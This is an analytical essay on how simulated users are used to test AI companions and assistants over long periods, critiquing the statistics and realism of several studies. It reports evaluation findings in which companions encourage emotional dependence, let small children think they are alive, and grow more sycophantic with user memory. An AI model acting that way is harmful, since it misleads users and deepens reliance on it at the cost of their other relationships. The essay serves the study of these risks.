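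So if Mia starts begging the companion on Day 12 not to leave, that is no reason to expect a real teenager to do so after twelve days. The ranking of the companions, or the order in which risks appear, might be more reliable than the dates. Researchers could check the ranking by repeating some runs with limits of 0.05 and 0.1 to see whether the same companions still do worst.

### What the judge model measures

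GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, scores each day's conversation from 0 to 4 on each risk dimension that applies, with 4 the safest. One dimension is whether a companion lets a small child believe that it is alive. If the child offers a hamburger, a companion that thanks the child for the delicious meal gets a 1, while one that kindly explains that it is a robot and runs on electricity gets a 3.

The scores cover only the companion's replies, so they don't measure Mia's dependence. She could become dependent on a companion that scores 4 every day, since honest and kind replies at any hour may also be hard to give up. She could also lose interest in one that scores 0, although the simulation would still make her talk to it for all 30 days. State variables such as separation anxiety come closer to measuring dependence, but a model sets those too, and nobody has checked them against real people.

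The judge also revises scores in hindsight. When a day scores 0 or 1, the judge searches earlier days for the reply that led to the low score. Shen and colleagues give the example of a companion that goes along with a child's hostile remark on Day 2 and produces something openly harmful on Day 5. The program then takes one point off each earlier day that the judge marks, and no day can lose more than one point this way. This could catch harm that builds up slowly, but a model told about a bad outcome and asked for its cause will probably name one even if no earlier reply was to blame.

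To validate the daily scores, three experts in psychology, education and AI safety scored 100 episodes without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.790 on quadratically weighted kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shen and colleagues report that agreement was nearly perfect for clearly safe and clearly unsafe episodes, and they regard the judge as a screening tool that cannot replace experts in borderline cases.

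Two features of this check raise the figure. The first is its quadratic weights, which count a one-point difference on a five-level scale as 94% agreement. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients' and physical therapists' ratings on a five-level scale had a kappa of 0.74 with quadratic weights but 0.58 with linear ones.

The sample was also chosen to cover all five scores, which tends to make kappa higher than in a sample where most cases are alike. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners agreed about the left eyes of 53 out of 60 dogs, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes fell into one category. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the two categories were about equally common, the same number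 of agreements gave a kappa of 0.77. Covering all five scores is a sensible way to test a judge on rare failures, but kappa could be lower on an ordinary mixture of days.

It is possible to estimate roughly how far apart the judge and the experts were. With quadratic weights,

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

If the judge and the experts each used all five scores equally often, the average squared difference expected by chance would be 4. A kappa of 0.790 would then mean an average squared difference of 0.84, or a typical disagreement of about 0.9 points. Random errors of that size largely cancel out in an average over many days, but they matter much more when a result depends on a single day's score.

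### The weakest areas

These are the six lowest-scoring dimensions, with average scores out of 4 after the judge's revisions.

| What the companion should do | Age of user | Domain | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the user's independence | 19–29 | Emotional dependence | 1.92 |
| Help the user reconnect with other people | 19–29 | Social skills | 2.06 |
| Avoid posing as an authority | 3–6 | Trust | 2.24 |
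| Avoid seeming to be alive | 3–6 | Telling what is real | 2.41 |
| Leave decisions to the user | 19–29 | Trust | 2.42 |
| Help with learning without taking over | 7–13 | Trust | 2.47 |

The two lowest scores relate to emotional dependence, since a dependent user relies on the companion too much and may lose touch with other people. By domain, trust and emotional dependence scored worst. The companions did better on tasks with a clear rule to follow, such as blocking harmful content or protecting private data.

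Unlike misplaced trust, poor handling of emotional dependence showed early in the month, which weakens the case for long simulations of dependence. If a companion accepts the role of Mia's only confidant in the first few days, a tester does not need a month to detect the problem. A long run may still be useful for studying what happens to Mia afterwards.

Vulnerability had a less obvious effect. When teenagers tested the limits of intimacy, all six companions scored lower with the moderately vulnerable persona than with either of the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that companions recognize open distress but overlook a user who gradually hints at secrecy or exclusivity. The pattern is probably not random noise. By chance, all six companions would score lowest with the moderate persona in only one of 3⁶ = 729 cases, and the probability of seeing this in at least one of 24 dimensions is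 about 3%. But all six met the same three personas, and the researchers designed the moderately vulnerable personas to be good at indirect probing, so one unusually cunning persona could explain the result.

The comparison between age groups is harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues identify early childhood and emerging adulthood as the most vulnerable stages, but GPT-4o played the users in only those two groups. Qwen-Max played the 7- to 13-year-olds and Llama 4 Maverick played the teenagers. The researchers chose the models after experts screened them for how well they played each age, which is reasonable for realism but makes it hard to separate the effect of the user's age from the effect of the model. The groups also have different risks, products and scoring rubrics. Swapping the models for a few runs would at least show whether GPT-4o is the reason those two groups appear most vulnerable.

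### How childlike the simulated children are

A model can sound like a child and still answer questions much better than a child would. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told six models to take a Norwegian reading test as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who does not always answer correctly. Real pupils got 69% of the questions right on average, and the models got 96% to 99%. Within each pair of models from the same company, the more capable one matched the pupils less closely. Even random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than the models did.

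A simulated four-year-old may likewise notice when a companion contradicts itself, although a real one would not. Theater-Stage-Judge uses state variables, such as confusion about what is alive, that counteract this tendency. They may make the child's messages more realistic, but the confusion then comes from the researchers' settings.

Checks on simulated children mostly concern how they talk. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated children with recordings of real ones. At ages 6 to 8, the average utterance length was 4.2 for the simulated children and 4.1 for the real ones. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), four clinicians assessed how much candidate simulators sounded like teenagers, without knowing which simulator had produced each conversation. Neither test shows that a simulated child would react to a companion as a real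 child does. Murali and colleagues say that testing this would require a large collection of children's conversations with AI, which does not exist.

### Whether the companions got worse

Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests systematically underestimate the risks to young users. Much of the evidence comes from one measure. For each run, they average all the daily scores so far and check whether this running mean is still at or above the baseline, which is the Day 1 score. If the scores are 3, 4, 2 and 2, the running means are 3, 3.5, 3 and 2.75, so the mean first falls below the baseline on Day 4. A curve shows the percentage of runs at or above their baseline each day. The area under the curve summarizes the month, and a value of 100 means that no run's mean ever fell below its baseline.

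On Day 1 the running mean is the Day 1 score, so every curve starts at 100% by definition and can only fall from there. Interpreting the decline requires knowing how far the curves would fall if the companions did not change.

Shen and colleagues do not give that comparison, but it is easy to calculate. Suppose a companion is equally good throughout the month and its daily scores vary at random. The scores are independent, spread symmetrically around their average, and precise enough never to tie. On any day after the first, the running mean is at or above the baseline if the average of the scores after Day 1 is higher than the Day 1 score. By symmetry, the probability of this is 50% on each day.

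So the curve drops from 100% to 50% overnight and stays there. Joining the 30 points with straight lines gives 29 intervals, the first with an average height of 75 and the others with a height of 50:

area = (75 + 28 × 50) / 29 = 50.9

(A plain average of the 30 daily percentages gives 51.7.)

The reported areas for the three levels of vulnerability range from 52.9 to 56.5, all slightly better than the figure for companions that never change. A real decline would lower the area. If the scores fell each day by a twentieth of their standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, the area would be about 37.

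The small differences between the levels are no more informative. Each level has 144 runs, and under the same assumptions chance alone would move its area by about 4 points either way. The gap between the highest and lowest levels is 3.6 points, smaller than the gap of about 6 points that three identical groups would typically show.

### How tied scores produce a gradual fall

The judge gives whole numbers, so ties are common, and ties can make a curve fall gradually over several weeks. A gradual fall may therefore not reflect deterioration, even though it looks more like deterioration than an overnight drop does.

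Suppose a companion scores 4 with probability q every day and 3 otherwise. If it starts with a 3, its running mean can never be below its baseline. If it starts with a 4, it keeps its baseline only until the first 3, after which no number of 4s can bring the mean back up to 4. The share of runs at or above their baseline on day t is therefore

share = (1 − q) + qᵗ

| Day | No ties | 4 on 80% of days | 4 on 95% of days |
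|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 95% |
| 5 | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| 10 | 50% | 31% | 65% |
| 20 | 50% | 21% | 41% |
| 30 | 50% | 20% | 26% |
| Area | 50.9 | 32.4 | 54.4 |

No companion in this table gets worse. The companion in the last column has an average score of 3.95 every day, yet three quarters of its runs end below their baseline. The companion in the middle column has a smaller area than the companion above whose scores did decline. The same thing happens with a companion that mostly scores 3 and sometimes 2.

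Real scores vary more than this, and averaging several dimensions into one daily score makes ties rarer. The companions may have changed, but the example shows that neither the shape of the curve nor the area is enough to establish whether they did.

The measure may also explain the odd result that young adults had the lowest average scores of any age group but stayed comparatively close to their baseline, while teenagers' scores fell the most. Scores in the middle of the scale can rise or fall, so good days can offset bad ones, but scores near the top have little room to rise. Two groups could therefore have different curves just because they start at different levels, even if neither deteriorates.

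Relying on Day 1 makes this worse, because the score for one day is partly luck. If a run begins with an unusually good or bad day, later scores will tend to be closer to the average. This is regression to the mean, and according to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, it is easily mistaken for the effect of a programme when there is no comparison group. The type of event also affects the score. If Day 1 happens to be an everyday scene and Day 2 a scene designed to provoke trouble, the score may fall even though the companion has not changed.

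### Revised scores and the twenty-day estimate

The curve also depends on whether it uses the original or revised scores. For example, a run might score 3 every day except for a 1 on Day 5.

| Scores used | Days at or above baseline |
|---|---|
| Original | 4 |
| Revised, with Day 2 marked as the cause | 1 |
| Revised, with Day 1 marked as the cause | 30 |

Marking Day 2 lowers the running mean immediately. Marking Day 1 lowers the baseline from 3 to 2, and the run then never falls below it. The transcripts are identical in all three rows. Because the judge looks for the earliest cause, it may mark Day 1 fairly often, which would hide a decline instead of exaggerating it. An analysis of change over time should use the original scores and report the revisions separately.

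Shen and colleagues also report that the risk estimate becomes stable only after 140 turns, or 20 days at seven turns a day, and they take this as a reason to run long simulations. But any running mean becomes more stable as it includes more days. On a scale from 0 to 4, a new score can move the mean by up to 2 points on Day 2 but only 0.2 on Day 20. If daily scores are independent, the random error in the average is 0.22 standard deviations after 20 days, compared with 0.38 after a week.

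That is a good reason to collect 20 days of conversation, but not necessarily from one relationship. First days with 20 different users would give an equally precise average. The length of the relationship matters only if 20 consecutive days give a different result from 20 first days, which researchers could test at the same cost.

### How to separate decline from chance

The existing transcripts would allow better tests. One is to shuffle the 30 scores within each run thousands of times and calculate the area for each shuffle. *Network Approach to Understanding Emotion Dynamics in Relation to Childhood Trauma* uses the same idea on repeated mood reports, reassigning each person's scores to random moments to see what the results look like when there is no real association. Shuffling the companions' scores keeps all the tied scores and the crowding near the top. If the companions got worse,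 the area for the true order should be smaller than nearly all the areas for the shuffled orders.

A weakness of shuffling is that it breaks up streaks of bad days, which may occur when, for example, a quarrel lasts a week and lowers several scores in a row. An alternative is to fit a straight line to each run and test whether the average slope is below zero, as *On summary measure analysis of linear trend repeated measures data* describes for repeated measurements in general. Each run then counts once, however streaky its scores are. It would be safer still to average the six slopes for each persona first, because all six companions meet the same 72 personas.

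Scores near the top of the scale remain a problem for this test. *Robustness of statistical methods* uses simulations to show that when many scores are at the maximum, the measured difference between groups shrinks towards zero and its margin of error narrows, so a real difference can look like strong evidence of no difference. Researchers should therefore report the share of days with each score alongside the slopes.

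To find out whether vulnerable users fare worse over time, researchers should compare the slopes for the three levels directly. If they instead test each level against its own Day 1, a significant decline in only one level doesn't show that the levels differ. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, simulated pairs of groups that changed by the same amount, and in 37% of cases only one of the two changes was significant. With three identical groups, the chance of such a mixed result can reach 75%.

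Even a clear decline in the companion's answers would not show what caused it. By Day 20 Mia may be lonelier, her requests may be harder to handle, and the events may have become more dramatic, so the companion might have answered the same messages just as badly on Day 1. To test whether memory contributes to the decline, researchers could send Mia's Day 20 messages to the companion with her three retrieved memories, with another user's memories, and with none, several times each.

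Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) did something similar with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They collected two weeks of chats from 38 students and compared the advice that models gave with and without this history. A memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversations were synthetic rather than the user's own. Because having any history at all affects some models, the version with someone else's memories is needed.

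The repetitions matter because a model can give different answers to the same message. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether models become more or less confident as a conversation goes on, and also asked each question five times in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.032 over a continuing conversation and by 0.004 over the fresh ones. The result is weak because the test used only 15 questions per model, but the fresh repeats show how much change to expect from noise.

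If the companion answers Mia's Day 20 messages well without her memories but badly with them, the history is making its answers worse, and a short test would miss this. If it answers badly either way, the long simulation was useful mainly for finding messages that draw bad answers, which anyone can then use to test other companions in a single day.

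## Sixty-session simulations built from donated chat histories

Most of the simulated users described so far, including Mia, began as a description written by a researcher or a model. Min and colleagues built theirs from the chat histories of 22 real people to study whether an assistant that remembers its users supports them well after a mental health crisis. They did not measure dependence, but a researcher who wanted Dana to resemble a real person could also start from chat histories.

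### From chat histories to personas

The donors were adults who regularly talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about everyday life and had also discussed their health. Each uploaded at least six months of conversations, with a median of 364 sessions. After removing identifying details, the researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3-70B, to turn the sessions into personas:

1. Topics: the model gave each session a topic. The researchers merged the resulting 266 topics into 16, including one called "Noise" for sessions that revealed nothing about the donor's life, such as homework answers. They discarded the noise.
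2. Journeys: for each topic, the model wrote a running overview of the donor's conversations and marked which sessions were relevant to it.
3. Facts: it extracted the smallest separate facts about the donor from the relevant sessions.
4. Stages: it combined related facts into stages, which later told the simulated user what to talk about.

If Dana had donated her history, her chats about swapping shifts and sleeping badly might have become a stage about adjusting to night work. The simulated Dana would then bring this up with the new assistant.

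The researchers also copied each donor's habits of speech and varied the way the simulated user communicated. There were six general tones, such as upset or reserved, six tones for health topics, and two levels of health knowledge:

22 donors × 6 × 6 × 2 = 1,584 personas

Each donor therefore accounts for 72 personas that share a life history but differ in manner. Because these personas are not independent people, Min and colleagues rightly pooled the results for each donor before testing for differences.

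Real chat histories include odd details and mundane errands that a model asked to invent a lonely person would probably leave out. Many people also start using a chatbot for practical tasks and confide in it only later, and a donated history can preserve that background. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that handled the donations and adds that researchers can link a private history to a separate questionnaire or clinical assessment. A study could then measure dependence without relying on the chats.

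But donors are not typical users. Min and colleagues started with 281 eligible people, screened 203 for valid donations and used 22, of whom 18 were under 35. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only a third of those succeeded. Requiring six months of regular use also excludes anyone who tried a chatbot and lost interest, and people ashamed of relying on one may not want to share their chats. Donated chats can also contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

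### What the checks on the personas show

Two researchers judged 83.6% of a sample of 244 extracted facts to be faithful to the conversations. They also judged 82.5% of the 56 stages made from these facts to be fit, meaning that the stage combined related facts without being too broad or narrow or losing something important. They agreed about 80% of the time. They did not correct the errors they found, because the aim was to measure how well the automatic process worked.

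An error in one fact out of six could affect many stages, because each stage combined about 4.4 facts on average. If errors were independent, the chance that a stage contained none would be

0.836^4.4 ≈ 0.45

Errors probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the real share of error-free stages may be higher. But any remaining mistake can recur in all 72 of a donor's personas.

Another check compared simulated messages with real ones. The researchers took personas from five people whose data they had set aside, and selected ten real and ten simulated messages for each. Three reviewers, who didn't know that some messages were real, rated whether each message was faithful to the persona. They rated 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones as faithful.

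This is good evidence that the simulated messages sounded like the people described. Although the figures are nearly identical, they are compatible with a true difference of about 7 percentage points in either direction, even if all 300 judgments were independent. The reviewers also rejected 12% of the donors' real messages, either because the personas were incomplete or because people do not always behave in character.

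The check cannot show whether the simulated users changed as the donors did. Reviewers rated messages individually, so their order should not have affected the result. If the real Dana took four months to trust her chatbot and the simulated Dana took two days, every simulated message could still sound like the real Dana.

In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared simulated patients with depression to people in acted or crowdsourced conversations, and found a fault of this kind in the simulated patients. At each of the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the people's messages still described their problems without much reflection. The simulated patients had largely stopped doing this by about the third turn, and their messages quickly became more positive.

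A simulation can also get outcomes wrong even when individual replies are plausible. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) had models play customers talking to a company's customer service. In the real conversations, 51.2% of customers left their contact details. General-purpose models did so in 5.8% to 79.7% of conversations, depending on the model. Training a model on whole conversations and their endings improved its predictions of who would leave their details. A similar check on donated histories would compare whole sequences of simulated and real sessions, including when a donor first confided in the chatbot and how often they came back.

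### A crisis after thirty sessions

Each simulation had 60 sessions, in which Qwen 3-8B, a small model, played the user and Gemma 4-31B played the assistant. Halfway through, the program replaced the user's ordinary conversation with a scripted crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Three mental health professionals helped decide how to portray the crises and what counted as good support.

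There were three conditions. In the control condition, no crisis happened. In the baseline condition, the user never mentioned the crisis again. In the callback condition, the user returned to it one to three times. The researchers ran every persona with each type of crisis in each condition:

1,584 personas × 3 types of crisis × 3 conditions = 14,256 simulations

Only the assistant had a memory that grew from session to session. The simulated user's later sessions followed the donor's stages and, in the callback condition, further scripts. This keeps the simulated user's life close to a real person's but leaves the assistant little room to change it.

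The assistant's memory was modeled on what outsiders have worked out about memory in commercial chatbots. After each session, the assistant could add or delete facts, which the program stored by topic with the simulated date. Before the assistant replied, the program gave it up to 6,144 tokens of memory, including a profile of the user, recent summaries and notes on each topic. The program chose notes by topic and date and, unlike the Smallville program, did not search for similar meanings.

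The summaries covered the last session and up to four older ones. A few sessions after the crisis, its summary could disappear from the prompt, leaving only what the assistant had stored as facts or topic notes. If the assistant then didn't ask how the user was coping, it may have lacked the information or may have had it and not used it. The researchers saved the memory shown in every session, so they could tell which had happened.

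In a small test, memory seemed to have little direct influence on the assistant's advice. Of its 13 recommendations in a single 30-session run, 3 followed from something in its memory, 2 contradicted something in it, and 8 did neither. But advice can be suitable without following logically from a stored fact.

Commercial assistants may also have memory designed for crises. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry information about serious risks between conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses across conversations about suicide and self-harm by 39% for the model that was then ChatGPT's default. The failure rates for Gemma may therefore not apply to ChatGPT, even if their memory is otherwise similar.

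### Whether the advice came at the right time

To judge timing, Min and colleagues placed the user in one of four recovery states. In the acute state, the user needs immediate help. In the settling state, the crisis has eased but the user is still hurting. In the open state, the user is ready to discuss next steps, and in the rebuilding state, the user is returning to a routine and getting longer-term help. A judge model looked for signs of these states in the user's messages. A fixed rule moved the user forward one state after two messages with suitable evidence, and any new crisis returned the user to the acute state.

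The judge also sorted advice into immediate coping, arranging continuing support, and longer-term treatment or change. It called advice premature if it went beyond what the user was ready for, and lagging if it stayed on immediate coping after the user was ready for more. Suggesting long-term therapy to someone still settling would usually be premature, unless they had asked about it.

After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same simulations. The researchers matched these stretches by topic, position and most common recovery state, and excluded turns when the user was in acute crisis. The rate was lower in the calm stretches for all 22 donors. So the assistant's poor timing was not just a general habit, at least with these simulated users.

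In a separate comparison, which covers different turns, premature advice fell from 20.8% in the baseline condition to 14.9% in the callback condition. This may be partly because users who returned to the crisis often asked for a next step, and advice that a user requests isn't scored as premature.

The timing also depended on which script the program drew for a callback.

| Script | Probability | What the user does | Premature advice |
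|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.50 | Reflects, asks for a next step and commits to it | 10.1% |
| Stall | 0.20 | Shows strong distress, then withdraws | 18.4% |
| Ambivalent | 0.20 | Feels both progress and hopelessness | 7.7% |
| Decoy | 0.10 | Claims to be fine but still shows distress | 3.4% |

The assistant pushed ahead most often when recovery stalled, which is a plausible and worrying failure. But part of the difference may come from the scoring. Suppose an assistant gives everyone the same mixture of advice: 60% immediate coping, 30% arranging support and 10% longer-term change. Ignoring advice that users ask for, the rates would be:

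| User's state | Premature advice | Lagging advice |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | 40% | 0% |
| Open | 10% | 60% |
| Rebuilding | 0% | 60% |

Users who stall probably spend longer in an early state, where more kinds of advice count as premature. A good assistant would adjust to this, so the result still reveals a weakness, but it does not show that the assistant treated stalled users worse than others in the same state.

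The assistant gave a plainly unhelpful response in only 1.8% of sessions after a crisis or callback, while 68.9% contained at least one behaviour the clinicians recommended. It left out expected support much more often. In the baseline condition, this happened in 82.7% of sessions for anxiety, 61.4% for self-harm and 59.3% for suicidal thoughts. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan next steps. These rates fell to 66.8%, 38.3% and 30.8% when the user returned to the crisis, perhaps because the assistant didn't have to raise it itself.

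More follow-up is not always better. Min and colleagues warn that an unprompted reminder could be unwelcome or encourage reliance on the assistant. Someone studying dependence would also want to know whether the follow-up directed the user towards other people or back to the chatbot.

The exact rates are uncertain because human annotators agreed with the judge model only 70.7% of the time on the type of advice and 69.4% of the time on the direction of the user's recovery. The comparison between crises and calm stretches is more reliable than either rate alone, since the same judge labelled both.

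### A recovery that the assistant could not change

The program chose the user's course after the crisis from the fixed probabilities in the table of scripts. The quality of the assistant's advice had no effect on them. For any two assistants A and B, the difference in the chance that a callback follows the recovery script is therefore

0.50 − 0.50 = 0

Even if the assistant gave cruel advice, the simulated user would still reflect, ask for help and commit to a next step in half of the callbacks. The user's own past didn't affect the choice of behavior either, so someone who had committed to seeing a therapist in one callback had the usual 20% chance of stalling in the next.

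The user's messages responded to the assistant, so conversations could vary within a script. But the design tests whether an assistant responds well to someone who is recovering or stalling, and cannot estimate whether the assistant makes recovery more likely. A study of dependence with the same design could test how an assistant treats a user who is becoming attached, but not how many users it would cause to become attached.

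Fixed probabilities suit the question Min and colleagues asked, since every assistant would face the same mixture of difficult situations. The researchers acknowledge that the 22 donors do not cover the full range of human emotional expression, and that the probabilities do not estimate how often real people recover or stall. They did not measure wellbeing or safety. They regard simulation as much better for finding out what an AI system would do than what a person would do.

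Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Controllable User Simulation*. In their example, one product recommendation leads to a purchase 80% of the time and another does 20% of the time. An old assistant recommended each equally often, so half its users bought something. A new assistant always makes the better recommendation, so 80% of its users should buy. But if the simulator uses the old 50% rate to decide whether each user will buy before the conversation begins, only half the new assistant's users will appear to buy.

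Their main concern is simulators trained on labels that someone assigned after reading whole conversations. Such a label can record an effect of the old assistant as a trait of the user. For example, if an unhelpful assistant made someone angry, the simulator may play an angry person however helpful the next assistant is. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced this fault and nine others in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. Three existing sets of checks each detected only five or six of the ten.

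Donated histories could cause the same mistake in a study of dependence. Suppose a donor wrote to their chatbot every night because it kept encouraging them to return. If the persona is written to like chatting every night, the simulated user may do so with any assistant, and the use of real data would make that result more convincing but no more accurate.

### Letting the user respond

Resending a donor's original messages to a new assistant would not work either. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) explains that a programmer's complaint to an AI assistant about a hasty change makes no sense if the new assistant has not made that change. When Kim, Wu and Kim tested an existing simulator that chose among a user's recorded messages, 96.1% of its replays contained at least one passive reply, such as telling the assistant to continue.

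Kim and colleagues instead recorded what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what had led them to make each request, so that the simulated user could complain only if the assistant gave it a reason to. They tested this by comparing an assistant that repeated actions the real user had objected to with one that avoided them. With their simulator, the assistant that avoided those actions did better in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half, while results with three rival simulators did not differ significantly from chance. A similar test for dependence could compare an assistant that repeats whatever drew a donor in with one that does not.

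Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest fixing only what is true of a simulated user before the conversation, including how strongly the user tends to react. Each reply can then change the rest.

The researcher must still decide how large these effects are. Suppose the chance of recovery depends on the share of advice that suits the user's state:

chance of recovery = 0.5 + k × (share of suitable advice − 0.8)

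If one assistant's advice is suitable 90% of the time and another's 70% of the time, their users recover at rates of 60% and 40% when k is 1, and 55% and 45% when k is 0.5. When k is 0, both rates are 50%, as in the scripted design. The simulation can measure how suitable the advice is, but k can only be determined from evidence from people.

When a simulated user responds to the AI, the model may also start playing a different person. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same simulated 30-year-old man talks to two AI health coaches. If one coach uses technical language, the model may start to play him as a serious athlete, although his persona doesn't include this. With the other coach, the model may play him as less active. A difference in his satisfaction with the two coaches would then partly reflect the difference between the athlete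 and the less active man.

To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something that the assistant could not have changed. For example, a researcher could ask Dana whether she had close friends at school. If she says yes in 30% of runs with a warm assistant and 60% with a brisk one, the difference between the two sets of answers is

½ × (|0.30 − 0.60| + |0.70 − 0.40|) = 0.30

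A value of 0 would mean the answers were distributed identically, though a small number of runs will usually produce some difference by chance. A value as high as 0.30 over many runs would suggest that the warm assistant was talking to a Dana with a lonelier past, which could explain why she became more attached to it.

Adding persona details directly relevant to the experiment reduced this problem, while less relevant details had inconsistent effects and sometimes made it worse. A donated history can supply many relevant details about a real person's friendships and habits, if the extracted facts are correct and describe the person's life before the assistant could have influenced it.

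## E2Sim: repetition and compounding errors over eight weeks of simulated life

If Dana's days were simulated as well as her chats, she would have friends whom the assistant could displace, but a long generated life can become repetitive. Gong and colleagues built E2Sim to prevent that. It simulates the work and home lives of ten people for 60 days. None of them talks to an AI assistant, so the results aren't direct evidence about dependence, but they show how simulated lives change between the first week and the eighth.

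### How E2Sim simulates a day

The ten people live in one city and belong to a university laboratory, a small lending company, a children's hospital ward or a software studio. Family, housing and work ties connect the four places. Mei, who works on the ward, is Dr. Chen's wife and the sister of Tomas, who works at the lender. Each person starts with two or three goals, such as submitting a paper. A day has six time slots and everyone takes one action per slot, which makes 3,600 actions in 60 days. Each slot has five steps:

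1. The program delivers any news that is due, such as a bank's reply or a concert announcement. People learn only what they could have seen or heard.
2. One prompt proposes a work goal and another proposes a goal for private life. After an exchange of arguments, the model picks one goal or both.
3. The model writes several versions of the action, with outcomes ranging from good to bad, and the program draws one at random.
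4. The model decides whether the action can happen fully, partly or not at all.
5. The program updates the person and the shared world, sends messages to others and schedules later consequences.

Everyone acts on the same snapshot of the world, so nobody can react to something that another person is doing in the same slot.

Step 3 uses a random draw because the model tended to produce good outcomes even when the prompt told it to consider setbacks. Gong and colleagues continued the simulation for 14 days with and without the draw. Without it, the share of actions that failed to turn out as stated fell from 49% to 19%, and exact repetition rose from 2% to 8%. If the simulation of Dana's life had the same bias, her sister would answer every letter, and Dana would have less reason to turn to the assistant.

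### Repetition over 56 days

Gong and colleagues compared E2Sim with four simpler methods that used the same model and the same starting scenario. Direct has the model write everyone's actions once a day, with the whole history in the prompt. Guided adds warnings about errors the researchers had seen in Direct. Per-Actor writes each person's actions separately, using that person's own history. Summary replaces the full history with a running summary and the records of the last three days.

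The researchers divided the first 56 days into eight weeks and took four measurements in each. Exact repetition is the share of actions that match another action word for word. New events are new series of related actions, such as running a study, repeating it after a failure and revising it. For individual consistency, a judge model uses a person's history to rate whether each of four traits (communication style, behaviour, goals and interests) should stay the same, might change or should change. It separately rates how much each trait changed. The two ratings produce a score from 0 to 4, and the researchers rescale the average to 0–100. Unsupported drift is the share of cases in which a trait should have stayed the same but changed materially.

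Exact repetition stayed at about 1% to 3% in E2Sim but reached roughly 35% to 60% in most of the simpler methods in the later weeks. The fitted increase was 0.18 percentage points a week for E2Sim and 5.2 to 7.1 for the others, or 36 to 49 points from the first week to the eighth. All the methods started many new events in the first week, and E2Sim then kept starting more than most of the others. A one-week test would have missed most of the difference between E2Sim and the other methods.

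The other two measurements don't favour E2Sim. Unsupported drift was similar for all the methods, and Direct scored higher on individual consistency. These are the results for the full 60 days:

| Measure | E2Sim | Direct | Guided | Per-Actor | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate actions | 22.3% | 73.5% | 62.8% | 60.5% | 71.0% |
| Meaningful events per 1,000 actions | 21.4 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
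| Individual consistency | 52.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 47.8 |

Each method ran only once, and the same model generated and scored the simulated lives, with no human ratings for comparison. The gap in repetition is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance might explain the differences in consistency.

The near-duplicates include actions that repeat an earlier pattern in different words without any new consequence. By this measure, more than a fifth of E2Sim's actions were repetitive too. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk freely for 1,000 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stayed close to where it began, and people discussing matched topics on Reddit expressed a wider range of meaning. Setting one model, Phi-4, to choose its words much more randomly multiplied its vocabulary by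 36 but reduced its range of meaning from 0.15 to 0.02. None of 13 remedies reliably helped. A simulated user could therefore describe the same lonely evening in different words for eight weeks, and a count of exact repeats would miss the repetition.

### Why a repetitive life can look consistent

Consistency rose when the simulated people could not form new long-term goals, possibly because someone who does the same thing every day rarely contradicts their own past. In that version, Mei went from arranging cover for breaks on the ward to taking one break after another, and the average number of actions in a new event fell from 8.7 to 2.

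Believability ratings don't reveal the problem either. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate all five 60-day records using a rubric adapted from SOTOPIA, but without giving it character profiles. Every person scored 9 out of 10 under every method, including Direct, where nearly three quarters of the actions were near-duplicates.

Direct's lead in consistency may also come from the mixture of cases it was scored on. The published counts make a rough check possible for three of the methods. In Direct, people changed without support in 61.5% of the cases where they should have stayed the same. Suppose the rate was equal for the other methods, and leave out the cases where either staying or changing would do. Then

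score = 100 × [share that should stay × 0.385 + share that should change × (1 − missed changes)]

| Method | Cases that should change | Missed changes | Estimated score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2Sim | 37% | 27.4% | 51 | 52.1 |
| Direct | 56% | 33.4% | 54 | 56.5 |
| Summary | 31% | 33.9% | 47 | 47.8 |

The estimates are close to the reported scores. All three methods did better on cases that called for a change than on cases that didn't, and Direct had the most cases that called for one. With the same mix of cases as Direct, E2Sim would score about 58 and come out ahead.

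The record contains many reasons to change despite being so repetitive, possibly because the judge model takes the reason from the description of the action itself. For example, "After reading the comments, Alex revises the draft" contains both a reason and a suitable response, so the judge could credit it every time it recurs.

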